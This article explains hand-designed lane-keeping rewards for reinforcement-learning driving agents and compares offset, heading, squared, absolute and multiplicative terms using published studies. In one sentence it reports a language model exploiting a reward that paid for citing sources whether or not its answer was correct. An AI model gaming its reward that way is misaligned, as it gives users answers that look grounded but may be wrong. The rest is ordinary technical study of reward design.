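# Hand-designed rewards for lane-keeping agents: penalties on lateral offset, heading error and slip angle, and where they fail

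## What a lane-keeping reward measures

Lane keeping is the task of holding a car in its lane by steering, and often by controlling its speed. In reinforcement learning, a program learns this task by driving, usually in a simulator, rather than by following programmed steering rules or copying a human driver. A reward function, or reward for short, scores each moment of driving with a number, and training adjusts the program to increase the total. Designers usually write the reward by hand from a few geometric measurements: how far the car is from the middle of the lane, how far it points away from the direction of the road and, if it slides, how far it slips sideways.

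### Four steps of driving

The program that learns is the agent. At each time step, typically a fraction of a second, it receives a description of the situation and picks an action, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. The rule that leads from situation to action is its policy. In current work the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, give the aim of training in its standard form, which is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return. The return is the sum of the rewards over a drive. Discounting shrinks later rewards by a factor γ (the discount factor, between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

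G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward from this year will do as an example. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, trained an agent in the simulator MetaDrive with the help of a world model, a learned model of how the scene changes in which the agent can practise. Their reward at each time step is

R = 1.0 × (distance gained along the lane) + 0.1 × (speed ÷ 80 km/h) − 1.0 × (offset ÷ lane width) + end term

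The first two terms count only while the car drives in the right direction. The end term is −40 for crashing or leaving the road and a bonus for finishing the route. The discount factor is 0.997. Suppose a car travels at 40 km/h on a single lane 3.5 m wide, moves 4 m along the lane at every step, and drifts steadily to one side.

| Step | Offset | Distance term | Speed term | Offset term | End term | Reward |
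|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 0.7 m | 4 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0 | 3.85 |
| 3 | 1.4 m | 4 | 0.05 | −0.4 | 0 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 2.1 m, off the road | 4 | 0.05 | −0.6 | −40 | −36.55 |

The plain sum is −25.0 and the discounted return is −24.7. Discounting hardly matters over four steps, but it cuts a reward 100 steps away to 74 per cent of its value and one 1,000 steps away to 5 per cent.

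The drive stops at step 4 because of a termination rule, a condition that ends a training drive and so cuts off all later reward. The fine of 40 is only part of what this costs the agent. Had the car stayed in the middle it would have gone on collecting 4.05 a step, so with fifty steps of road still ahead it also forfeits about 200. (If a reward comes out negative at every step, the effect is reversed, and an early end spares the agent further penalties.)

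The weights determine how the terms trade off against each other. In this reward, the gain from one metre of progress equals the penalty for being a full lane width off centre for one step. The trade-off also depends on the length of the time step. The distance term adds up to the metres driven whatever the step length, but the offset penalty applies at every step, so halving the step length doubles the total penalty for driving off centre over the same driving time. This is calculated from the formula, not observed in the trained agent. Some designers remove the dependence by multiplying the offset term by the step length in seconds.

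### Offset, heading and slide

Every measurement of this kind needs a reference path, the line the car is meant to follow. This is usually the lane centre, but sometimes the recorded trajectory of an earlier drive. For example, a car in a straight lane might be half a metre to the left of the centre, which is its reference path, and point 5 degrees to the right of the lane's direction. It is also sliding, moving forward along its own length at 20 m/s and towards its own left at 1.05 m/s. The driver has turned the front wheels 3 degrees to the left, and the car is not rotating at this instant. In ISO's vocabulary *Road vehicles* (1991), which a newer edition has replaced, left is positive.

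| Quantity | What it is | In the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-track error, or lateral offset | Perpendicular distance from the car to the reference path | +0.5 m |
| Heading error | Angle between the way the car points and the way it should point | −5° |
| Sideslip angle | Angle from the car's heading to its direction of travel: arctan(sideways speed ÷ forward speed) | arctan(1.05 ÷ 20) = +3° |
| Course | Direction in which the car actually moves: heading plus sideslip | −5° + 3° = −2° |
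| Tyre slip angle | Angle between the way a tyre points and the way it travels | Front 0°, rear 3° |

If the car moved in the direction it points, it would close on the centre line at 1.7 m/s and reach it in about 0.3 seconds. But its course is only 2 degrees to the right, so it closes at 0.7 m/s and takes about 0.7 seconds. If the sideslip angle were 8 degrees, the car would move away from the centre line while still pointing towards it. A reward that uses heading error alone gives the same score in all three cases.

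The tyre slip angle is a different quantity. It produces the cornering force, which grows roughly in proportion to the angle for the first few degrees, then levels off and falls. In the scene, the car as a whole is sliding, but only the rear tyres are slipping, while the front tyres roll exactly where they point. Papers on drifting often use "slip angle" to mean the car's sideslip angle, so readers have to check which angle a formula contains.

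Angles bring one more trap. Suppose the road runs at −179 degrees on the compass of the simulator and the car points at 179 degrees. The two directions are 2 degrees apart, but subtraction gives 358. A penalty proportional to the error comes out 179 times too large, and a squared penalty about 32,000 times. The cure is angle wrapping, which brings the difference Δ into the range from −180 to 180 degrees:

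wrap(Δ) = ((Δ + 180) mod 360) − 180

With Δ = 358, this gives 538 mod 360 = 178, and 178 − 180 = −2, so the car points 2 degrees to the right of the road. The remainder must be non-negative. In C and several related languages, the remainder of a negative number is negative, so the formula fails for differences below −180.

Representing an angle by its cosine and sine avoids the jump from 360 to 0 degrees, since the cosine of 358 degrees equals the cosine of 2. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) notes that many designers feed the car's direction to the network in this form for that reason. This helps with the inputs, but a reward term that contains the angle itself still needs wrapping.

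### The outcome and its stand-in

People want a car to get them where they're going safely, legally and in reasonable comfort, not just to stay near the middle of a lane. The research literature lists much the same goals. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts the terms of driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and conformance to traffic rules, plus a group that serves only to help training. In their survey, Li and colleagues put completing the task first, then consider how safely, efficiently, comfortably and lawfully the car did it.

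Lateral offset is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and researchers disagree about what it stands in for. Delavari and colleagues class both offset and heading terms as safety. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a paper on risk-aware rewards, classes staying within the lane as following traffic rules. Both classifications make sense, because a car far from the centre is more likely to hit something and also more likely to cross a line. Close to the centre, however, the connection is weak. A car 1.8 m wide that runs half a metre off the middle of a 3.5 m lane still has 35 cm between its side and the line. It loses reward at every step even though it has harmed nobody and broken no rule.

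Designers still have good reasons to use the proxy. The first is that it can be measured at every moment. A training drive in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) lasts up to 67 decisions, one every 0.3 seconds. If the only reward came at the end, for success or failure, the agent would have to work out which of those decisions had earned it. Goto, Kizumi and Iwasaki add in *Design of Reward Function on Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving* (2023) that such a reward ignores how the car drove, so two cars that arrive get the same score even if one drove roughly. They scored both the car's state and its actions throughout the drive, and their agents learned to take the inside of corners and to brake hard for sharp curves.

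Offset is also easy to compute. A simulator stores the car's exact position, and CARLA, the open-source driving simulator that Delavari and colleagues survey, reads its lane markings from the same files that describe the map. Calculating the offset from these takes only a little trigonometry.

A hand-designed reward is also easy to understand. In *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a project with a model car, the reward is the speed reward minus the distance from the lane centre. Leaving the track, or entering its sections in the wrong order, brings a penalty of 10 and ends the drive. It is easy to see that without the speed term the car could drive to the middle of the lane and stop there, and the paper gives this as its reason for including the term. The main alternative is to infer a reward from recordings of expert drivers.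 According to *Balancing Progress and Safety*, that takes a large amount of high-quality data and yields a reward that is hard to explain.

In their survey, Li and colleagues treat a bonus for staying near the centre line as reward shaping, which is extra reward that guides the agent toward doing the task. They say the bonus quickly teaches a car to stay on the road, but warn that it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Potential-based shaping, which rewards only the change in a score from one state to the next, does not change the best policies.

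### How designers join the terms

*Balancing Progress and Safety* describes the job of a driving reward as combining conflicting aims into a single number. Most designers do this with a weighted sum, in which each error has its own partial reward and weight. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) uses five such terms, one of which is the negative square of the car's distance from the centre of its target lane. Because the distance is squared, the penalty grows faster than the error, from 0.25 at 0.5 m to 4 at 2 m.

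Multiplying partial rewards can rank cars differently from adding them when one of the rewards is low. Suppose offset and heading each earn a partial reward between 0 and 1. A car that earns 0.9 and 0.1 has the same sum as a car that earns 0.5 on both, but the first car's product is 0.09 and the second's is 0.25. Multiplying therefore favours the car that does tolerably on both.

A speed multiplier makes the reward a product, scaling the other terms in proportion to the car's speed. *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* (2026) scales a sum of offset, heading, sideslip and speed terms in this way, and reduces the total further when the car falls below a threshold speed. If the multiplier is the speed itself, a stationary car earns nothing, however well placed it is.

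Termination rules can also discourage a car from straying, without any formula for small errors. *Argus* (2026), a system that learns to drive partly in scenes rebuilt from recorded journeys, uses the recorded path as its reference. Its corridor term gives no penalty within 2 m of that path. Beyond 2 m the penalty is 0.25 per second for each further metre, and at 4 m the drive ends with a reward of −3. A car 3 m from the path would take 12 seconds to accumulate a penalty that large, so the termination rule provides most of the deterrent. The paper calls the term a constraint rather than a pull towards the recorded path, and the agent chooses its own position inside the corridor.

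In practice designers mix these methods. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a progress reward, based on speed and how well the car points along the lane, with a small reward for moving. It penalizes stopping, driving near the edge, and heading error outside a dead zone, a range of small angles that carry no penalty. If the simulator cannot place the car in a valid position on the lane, the reward is a flat −5.

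### How common lane-centre terms are

Delavari and colleagues reviewed around 100 papers on reinforcement learning in CARLA. By a count of the references in their table of reward terms, 38 papers penalise distance from the lane centre or planned path and 31 reward alignment with the road. Of these, 23 do both, so 46 use at least one of the two. Collision penalties are more common, appearing in 72 papers. Only 26 papers reward the agent for reaching its destination or finishing the task, fewer than penalise distance from the lane centre or path. In 29 papers, the drive ends if the agent strays too far, with a typical limit of 2 to 3 m. The review excludes studies with several learning agents and those in other simulators, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

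Researchers still use hand-designed lane-keeping rewards in work on other topics. In a March 2026 paper on a world model, Li and colleagues used a reward that divides lateral offset by lane width. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation* states that reward design is not its main contribution. Such terms may persist partly because researchers who want to test something else need a reward that works, and a lane-centre penalty is readily available.

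Lane-centre terms also survive in self-play, where many copies of an agent learn by driving among one another. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, follow an earlier system called Gigaflow and score position at every step while the car points within 60 degrees of the road's direction:

R = C × (−|B − s| + 0.05 ÷ exp(|B − s| − 0.5))

Here s is the distance from the road centre in metres, C is a weight, and B is a preferred offset of up to 30 cm to either side. Both C and B are drawn at random for each agent so that the simulated traffic contains different kinds of driver. The formula gives a positive reward only within about 8 cm of the preferred line.

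The effect of such a term depends on its weight. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* has a similar lane-centring term and also randomises its weight during training, then uses a fixed "careful-driver" setting after training. At that setting, the published formula gives a total penalty of about 0.03 to a well-aligned car that stays half a metre off centre for a whole 20-second drive. The penalty for a collision is at least 3, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1.

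## Keeping to the centre without weaving

Rewarding a car for staying near the lane centre does not guarantee that it will drive straight. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes an agent that drove through CARLA's simulated towns using a single front camera. The agent won the camera-only track of the 2019 CARLA challenge, which required it to keep its lane, follow directions at intersections, and brake for traffic lights and pedestrians. Earlier agents, rewarded only for speed and position, weaved from side to side near the lane centre. The researchers then added a reward term for the car's angle to the road.

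### The three partial rewards

The paper describes the terms mostly in words. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a critical review of driving rewards, gives the full formula, partly from correspondence with the paper's author:

R = speed term + 0.5 × position term + 0.5 × rotation term

| Partial reward | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | 1 − (gap between actual and desired speed ÷ 40 km/h) | 0 to 1 |
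| Desired position | −(offset ÷ 2 m) | −1 to 0 |
| Desired rotation | −(heading error ÷ 10°), or ÷ 25° when turning at an intersection | −1 to 0 |

The desired speed is 40 km/h on an open road. It falls linearly to zero as the car approaches a red light or an obstacle. The drive ends, with a reward of −1, if the car strays more than 2 m from the reference path, hits anything, runs a red light or stands still for no reason. There is no bonus for arriving, because in training the route continues until one of these failures occurs. The agent makes ten decisions a second, with a discount factor of 0.99.

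### What weaving costs

Suppose the car drives at the desired speed along a sine wave that swings 0.2 m to either side of the centre. Its mean distance from the centre is 0.2 × 2/π, or 0.127 m, so the position term averages −0.064. At half weight, this reduces the reward by 0.032 per step on average, so the weaving car receives 0.968 where a car driving straight down the centre receives 1. Driving 1.3 km/h too slowly would reduce the reward by the same amount.

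This calculation uses the final formula. The paper does not give the weights of the earlier version, but even at full weight the position term would have reduced the reward by only 6.4 per cent. This agrees with the paper's explanation that weaving near the centre earned almost as much as going straight.

The wavelength of a weave does not affect the mean offset, so a car that weaves every 10 m loses as much reward to the offset penalty as one that weaves every 80 m, or one that drives straight 12.7 cm to the left of the centre. A shorter wavelength does increase the mean heading error, which for a gentle weave is four times the amplitude divided by the wavelength, in radians. The table gives the loss per step on an ordinary stretch of lane, for a car that points along its own path without sliding.

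| Length of one full weave | Mean heading error | Lost through position | Lost through rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4.6° | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 20 m | 2.3° | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 40 m | 1.1° | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 80 m | 0.6° | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At 40 km/h, a 20 m weave takes 1.8 seconds. With the rotation penalty, this weave reduces the reward by about 15 per cent instead of 3. Agents still lose little reward for long, slow weaves, and the penalty is only 40 per cent as strong in turns at intersections.

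Even without the rotation term, the formula gives straight driving the highest return, so an agent that maximised it exactly would not weave. But a learning agent works from estimates of future reward. Endless perfect driving has a discounted return of 100 and endless weaving has one of 96.8, and a single steering decision, which lasts a tenth of a second, changes the return by much less than that gap of 3.2. Small errors in the estimates could easily hide the effect of each decision.

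### With and without the rotation term

To measure what each part contributed, Toromanoff and colleagues trained more agents, each with one part removed or changed. They tested each agent on ten routes of ten intersections, ten times per route, in varying weather. They ended a drive early only if the car left the road. They measured weaving as the mean angle between the car and the road.

| Agent | Intersections crossed | Lights passed legally | Pedestrians passed safely | Mean angle |
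|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward, 27 steering positions | 75.8% | 98.3% | 81.6% | 0.84° |
| Full reward, 9 steering positions | 74.4% | 98.5% | 84.6% | 0.88° |
| No rotation term | 64.7% | 99% | 77.7% | 1.39° |
| Full reward, agent picks steering changes | 64.5% | 98.7% | 85.1% | 1.64° |
| Constant desired speed | 50.3% | 31% | 42% | 1.51° |

With the rotation term, the mean angle fell from 1.39 to 0.84 degrees and the share of intersections crossed rose from 64.7 to 75.8 per cent. One training run took more than a week, and the researchers report repeat runs only for a separate set of experiments on image processing. In that set, two runs of their standard design averaged 64.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The 11-point difference is therefore probably real, though it seems to come from one run of each agent. Vergara compared six driving rewards and found something similar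 about alignment.

The form of the agent's output also affected weaving. The agent in the fourth row had the full reward, but it output a change to the previous steering angle instead of the angle itself. It weaved more than the agent whose reward had no rotation term, which surprised the researchers. This is possibly because the wheels stay turned until the agent straightens them, so it must start undoing each correction before the car reaches the centre.

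Early agents also swung about and failed to stay in their lane because they had only five steering positions. Averaging the outputs of three snapshots from the same training run greatly reduced the weaving, and all the figures in the table include this averaging. The agent with a constant desired speed also had the rotation term, yet its mean angle was 1.51 degrees. That figure is harder to interpret because an agent that seldom stops at lights spends less time standing still and in line with the road.

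Later designers have penalised changes in steering directly. Roach, the agent in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021), is trained with a similar reward. It loses 0.5 per metre of offset, 1 per radian of heading error, and a flat 0.1 whenever the steering differs by more than 0.01 from the previous step. On the 20 m weave, it would lose 0.064 per step for position, 0.04 for heading and up to 0.1 for steering. A weave avoids the steering penalty if every change stays below the threshold. *CaRL* (2025) reports that training with Roach's reward can also get stuck on not driving, which scores well on position and orientation.

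Camera-driven agents that learned by imitating Roach still oscillated when sun glare hid the lane markings. The paper suggests giving them memory, which would leave the reward unchanged. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) also uses methods outside the reward, in this case for a heavy robot that steers by skidding. The reward penalises flips in steering direction, and two further mechanisms act directly on the robot's turning to remove the remaining wiggles.

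The original problem has recurred. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a language model to critique a driving reward, which the researchers then revise. One revision raised the weight on progress from 0.25 to 0.80, cut the weight on smoothness from 0.80 to 0.25, and capped the penalties. According to the language model GPT-5.2, the revised reward let the agent earn a decent return from progress and survival while its steering oscillated, until it drifted off the road on sharper or longer bends.

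### Red lights without a speed target

The agent with a constant desired speed failed in another way. Its target was 40 km/h everywhere, so it could learn to brake only from the −1 penalty and the end of the drive. It ran about 70 per cent of the traffic lights, while a car that ignored them would have run about 75 per cent, since they were green a quarter of the time. It also hit more than half of the pedestrians.

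Stopping was still the better choice under the formula. Below the target, the speed term is proportional to speed, so (discounting aside) a car collects the same total on its way to the stop line whether or not it brakes. If it then runs the light, it gets −1 and nothing afterwards, whereas if it waits, it earns 0 per step until the light turns green and then starts earning again. But after a 20-second wait, discounting has cut the value of the road ahead to 13 per cent, and the agent must sit through a red light in training with no reward to discover that waiting is worthwhile. Under the full reward, a car standing at the light earns 1 at every step.

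The adaptive target solves the problem by teaching the agent the right speed for each context, using information that the agent does not have when tested. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* calls the reward "somewhat supervisory" for this reason. The agent also learns mistakes in the target. Roach's target speed comes from a rule-based obstacle detector that counts vehicles in neighbouring lanes as obstacles, and Roach learned to slow down for them on freeways.

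### Squared and absolute penalties

The position term in the 2019 reward is linear, so each further centimetre of offset reduces the reward by the same amount. Many designers square the offset instead, as *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* does, and some drifting controllers use exponential penalties. The slope of a squared penalty is proportional to the error, so the penalty is almost flat near zero. If the 2019 position term had been squared, the 0.2 m weave would have reduced the reward by 0.25 per cent instead of 3.2 per cent.

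The cosine of the heading error is just as flat near zero. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* multiplies speed by this cosine in its progress reward, and the 20 m weave would lower that term by only 0.1 per cent.

A flat penalty can also let a car, or any other machine, settle slightly off its target. Control engineers call the remaining error steady-state error. Engel and Babuška studied it in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control* (2014), using a simulated robot arm that had to swing from hanging straight down to horizontal. They penalised the squared angle error and, more lightly, the squared speed. They didn't penalise motor voltage, because that alone could have caused an offset. The arm quickly got close to horizontal but stopped short of it.

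With the squared reward, about the first 10 of 100 time steps produced more than 90 per cent of the total penalty, compared with some 60 per cent with absolute errors. Discounting increased this emphasis on the start of the movement, because it made the sum of the small penalties for a lasting offset level off before it could outweigh the early differences. Over 50 experiments with each reward, the mean steady-state error was 0.142 radians (8 degrees) for squared errors and 0.045 radians (under 3 degrees) for absolute ones.

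Squaring the error did help the arm improve faster early in training. A steeper penalty near zero did not always help. Using the square root of the error, which is even steeper there, made learning unstable and left a mean error of 0.249 radians.

Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, ran the comparison on simulated cars. In the lane-change task, the car starts 4 m from the centre line of its new lane at 30 m/s and has 15 seconds to settle there. The squared reward is

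R = −⅓ × [(offset ÷ 4 m)² + (steering angle ÷ 5°)² + (steering rate ÷ its maximum)²]

The absolute version replaces each square with an absolute value. In the cruise-control task, the car must settle at a set distance behind another car. Spacing, requested acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration replace the three steering quantities.

The car ended the lane change 2.3 cm off the centre line when the reward penalised squared errors, and 0.055 mm off when it penalised absolute errors. Squaring left little incentive to correct the 2.3 cm, because one step at the initial offset of 4 m incurs the same penalty as about 30,000 steps at 2.3 cm, or 50 minutes of driving. With absolute errors, the equivalent is 174 steps, or 17 seconds.

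As with weaving, the squared reward still gives the right behaviour the highest score. A numerical solver that used the same reward and a model of the car finished within 0.0024 mm of the line. The solver scored −3.80 over the whole manoeuvre, and the learned agent scored −3.81.

Absolute errors made the control less smooth. The steering rate fluctuated more in the lane change, and the cruise-control car's acceleration changed in sharp spikes, which passengers feel as jerks. This is probably because absolute penalties do not favour spreading a change over time. The squared penalty for ten units of steering change is 100 if the change happens in one step, but totals 10 if it is spread evenly over ten steps. The absolute penalty is 10 either way. Wang and colleagues switched all three terms at once, so their experiment does not show whether an absolute penalty on offset alone, with squared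 penalties on steering, would avoid the spikes.

### Adding up the error

Their own remedy keeps the squared terms and adds an integral term, an idea from classical control. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains it with a robot that climbs a slope. If the drive force is proportional to the speed error, the robot needs some error to produce any force, so it settles below the target speed. A controller that also accumulates the error keeps increasing the force until the error is gone.

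Wang and colleagues put the accumulated error into the reward:

Extra penalty = w × (accumulated absolute error ÷ a fixed scale)²

Accumulating errors from the start made training very slow, and sometimes it failed to converge. The first method therefore starts accumulating them only when the car should have settled, at step 30 of 150 in the lane change. The second method is for cases where that time isn't known in advance. It counts every error but gives very little weight to those in the first half of the drive.

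| Reward | Final spacing error, cruise control | Final offset, lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 270 mm | 23 mm |
| Squared plus integral, first method | 7.3 mm | 0.18 mm |
| Squared plus integral, second method | 9.2 mm | 0.49 mm |
| Absolute | 2.9 mm | 0.055 mm |

Both methods removed most of the error without large spikes. Under the published formula and weights, if a car stayed 2.3 cm off the line, the first method's integral term would subtract about 0.14 from its total reward over the manoeuvre, while the squared offset term would subtract only about 0.001.

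The tests were easy. Each task had a single starting position, the lane change took place on a straight road, and the lead car in the other task drove at constant speed. The accumulated total never falls, so a car that corrects its position late is still penalised for old errors. The agent also does not receive the total as a measurement, so two situations with identical measurements can earn different rewards.

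The improvement may matter little for ordinary lane keeping. *Physical AI* notes that how much zero steady-state error matters depends on the task. An offset of 2.3 cm hardly changes a car's distance from the lane markings, but passengers would notice jerky steering. Based on these results, a plain squared penalty looks adequate for a lane change, though the same type of penalty left the robot arm 8 degrees from its target.

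Designers can also put the integral outside the reward. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) gives the agent a second output for each control. An integrator sums this second output over time and adds the total to the command. The method doubles the number of outputs, and Wang and colleagues consider their own approach easier because it leaves the network unchanged. *BLIP-FusePPO* (Hosseini Miangoleh, Aghdasian and Abdollahi, 2025) computes a classical steering correction, including an integral term, and gives it to a lane-keeping agent as an extra input. It limits the integral to a fixed range because the integral could otherwise keep growing while the steering is at its limit, making the car overshoot.

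## Adding or multiplying the terms: six rewards compared

Most designers add their reward terms, but Vergara (2019) also tried multiplying them. In *Accelerating Training of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agents*, a master's thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Vergara trained one agent design under six rewards. The sixth multiplies the same three terms that the fifth adds.

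### One lap, six rewards

The agent had to drive three laps of a 1,245 m route on country roads with seven intersections and no other traffic. It used a single front camera and controlled the steering and throttle, but had no brake. A drive ended early if the car strayed more than 3 m from the lane centre or, after the first five seconds, fell below 1 km/h. In training, the car restarted from the last checkpoint it had reached, with checkpoints every 50 m, so it practised the stretch where it had just failed.

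Vergara built the rewards from four partial rewards. In the formulas, v is the speed in km/h, d the offset in metres and α the size of the heading error in degrees.

| Partial reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Target speed, T | v ÷ 20 up to 20 km/h, then 2 − v ÷ 20 |
| Speed band, B | v ÷ 15 below 15 km/h, 1 from 15 to 20, then 1 − (v − 20) ÷ 5 |
| Centring, C | 1 − d ÷ 3 |
| Alignment, A | 1 − α ÷ 20 up to 20°, then 0 |

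| Reward | Per step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | v | The baseline, which Kendall and colleagues had used on a real car; exceeding 20 km/h ends the drive |
| Reward 1 | T | Speeding costs some reward but no longer ends the drive |
| Reward 2 | T + C | Pay for staying near the lane centre |
| Reward 3 | B + C | Full pay for any speed from 15 to 20 km/h |
| Reward 4 | B + C + A | Pay for pointing along the road |
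| Reward 5 | B × C × A | High pay only if speed, position and heading are all good |

Rewards 1 to 5 also give −10 when the car strays or stalls. Vergara introduced the speed band because the agent could rarely hold exactly 20 km/h. The resulting fluctuations in the speed term made it harder to learn how steering affected the centring term.

### What the agents did

| Reward | Longest drive | Training time | Driving in the best run |
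|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 2,431 m | 10 h | Several drives ended because the car slightly exceeded the limit |
| Reward 1 | 3,753 m | 4 h | Unsteady steering on straights and bends, but reliable turns |
| Reward 2 | 2,115 m | 8 h | Slowed before turns and descents; still weaved; left the road near a sharp turn |
| Reward 3 | 3,774 m | 13 h | Handled sharp turns; still weaved |
| Reward 4 | 3,714 m | 8 h | Much smoother; cut corners; swung left and right downhill |
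| Reward 5 | 3,721 m | 9 h | Steadier still, also downhill; cut fewer corners; took some turns wide, onto the grass or into the next lane |

Rewards 1, 3, 4 and 5 each produced an agent that could drive about three laps. Reward 1, whose only lane-keeping term is the penalty for leaving the lane, reached that level fastest. Adding a centring term made the result worse, and Vergara concluded that rewarding centring may be less useful than he had expected. The alignment term had the clearest effect on steering, as it did for Toromanoff and colleagues.

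The differences in distance and training time are weak evidence about the rewards. Vergara shows the best run of each agent and reports no repeated training under the same conditions. In an earlier experiment with a target speed of 10 km/h and more random exploration, an agent with Reward 2 did complete three laps, after about 11 hours. Reward 5 also gave very different results in later experiments. One agent drove 3,739 m, but two others drove only 2,075 and 2,708 m on an updated version of the map and with a wider angle limit.

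Mean offset did not distinguish smooth steering from weaving. In their best runs, the Reward 4 agent drove smoothly and averaged 0.53 m from the lane centre, while the Reward 3 agent weaved and averaged 0.54 m. As with the 2019 offset penalty, a weaving car and one that drives steadily off centre can score the same. The mean angle to the road, which Toromanoff and colleagues measured, distinguishes the two. Vergara suggested basing a future reward on how much the last ten offsets vary.

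### A sum as OR, a product as AND

Vergara explained the product in terms of logic. Under a sum, perfect centring can make up for a bad speed, and the right speed can make up for being far off centre, so the sum works roughly like OR. A product works roughly like AND, because the reward is high only if every factor is. *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) interprets sums and products the same way in objectives for language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), also about language models, describes the weakness of a sum in practice. The model earned points for grounding its answer in sources whether or not the answer was correct, and it learned to exploit this.

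Suppose a car drives at 17 km/h, 1.5 m off centre and 10 degrees off the road's direction. Its partial rewards are 1 for speed, 0.5 for centring and 0.5 for alignment.

- Reward 4: 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, out of a possible 3
- Reward 5: 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, out of a possible 1

A centred car at the same speed that points 20 degrees off also earns 2.0 under the sum, but it earns nothing under the product. A car that drives perfectly straight along the lane centre at only 1.5 km/h earns 2.1 out of 3 under the sum and 0.1 out of 1 under the product. Under Reward 4, the car therefore keeps moving largely because of the rule against driving below 1 km/h.

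For a car that is already driving well, the two formulas are almost the same. If the speed is in the band, and the car loses a on centring and b on alignment, then

Sum = 3 − a − b

Product = (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab

With a lateral offset of 0.3 m and a heading error of 2 degrees, a and b are both 0.1, so the sum falls by 0.20 and the product by 0.19. Because the sum gives 2 additional points per step, the agent loses more reward if a drive ends early, but this does not change how it should trade offset against heading. The formulas therefore do little to explain why the Reward 5 agent steered more steadily on straight roads. The difference may have been chance, or an effect of earlier training, when errors were larger.

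When one error is large, multiplication also weakens the incentive to correct the others. If the car 1.5 m off centre moves 0.3 m closer, the sum rises by 0.1 whatever the car's heading. The product rises by 0.1 if the car is straight, by 0.05 if it is 10 degrees off and not at all if it is 20 degrees off.

A sum also lets the designer set priorities through weights. Weights have no such effect in a product, as *UtilityMax Prompting* points out, because doubling one factor doubles the whole reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. In Reward 5, doubling a factor would only make the separate −10 penalty count for less. To make heading matter more, the designer has to change the shape of its factor, for example by lowering the 20-degree limit.

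Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, used a weighted sum of nearly the same speed, centring and alignment terms, and tuned the weights during training. They were mainly testing a filter that corrects unsafe steering, but they also trained an agent without it on a road with stationary pedestrians. Over 200 test drives, that agent completed 95 per cent of the track on average and hit a pedestrian in 8.5 per cent of drives. So adding these terms can work, though the experiment didn't compare it with multiplying them.

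Their sum has a fourth term, which grows with the distance to the nearest obstacle and reaches its maximum at 20 m. If there is no obstacle, the published definition sets the distance to zero. This definition gives the agent a higher reward when a pedestrian is 20 m away than when the road is empty. The paper does not report any behaviour that resulted from this.

### Beyond twenty degrees

Reward 5 is zero once the heading error reaches 20 degrees, whether the car is 25 or 60 degrees off and whether it is centred or about to leave the lane. The immediate reward therefore doesn't indicate which way to recover. The agent can still learn to turn back, because doing so leads to reward later, but it has to discover this by trial and error. Reward 4 also stops distinguishing headings at 20 degrees, but it still gives credit for speed and centring.

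This could matter in sharp turns, where a car that turns in late can easily point more than 20 degrees away from the road and then earns nothing whether or not it runs wide. Reward 5's agent took some turns wide, but Vergara did not test whether the flat region was the cause.

In later experiments he raised the limit from 20 to 180 degrees so that the agent would still get a signal beyond 20. The wider limit makes small errors much cheaper:

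| Heading error | Lost with a 20° limit | Lost with a 180° limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3° (average of the 20 m weave above) | 11.5% | 1.3% |
| 10° | 50% | 5.6% |
| 20° | 100% | 11% |
| 60° | 100% | 33% |

With the new limit, the agents steered more noisily than the original Reward 5 agent. Vergara suspected the more detailed map or a change in how the simulator kept time. The agents also explored more randomly at the start of training, which he had found makes steering jerkier. The weaker alignment term is another possible cause, since weakening it removed most of the penalty for weaving.

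Another way to keep a large error from cancelling the rest of the reward is to limit how far each factor can fall. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which scores the reasoning of language models, multiplies penalty factors of the form 1 − λr, where r is the share of faulty steps and λ is less than 1, so no factor can reach zero. Applied to Reward 5 with λ = 0.9, this would leave a badly misaligned car a tenth of its reward for speed and position, and improving either would still raise the total. The alignment factor itself would remain flat beyond 20 degrees.

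*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses a sum in which the penalties stop growing:

−10 × min(offset, 1.5)² − 50 × min(heading error, 0.5)²

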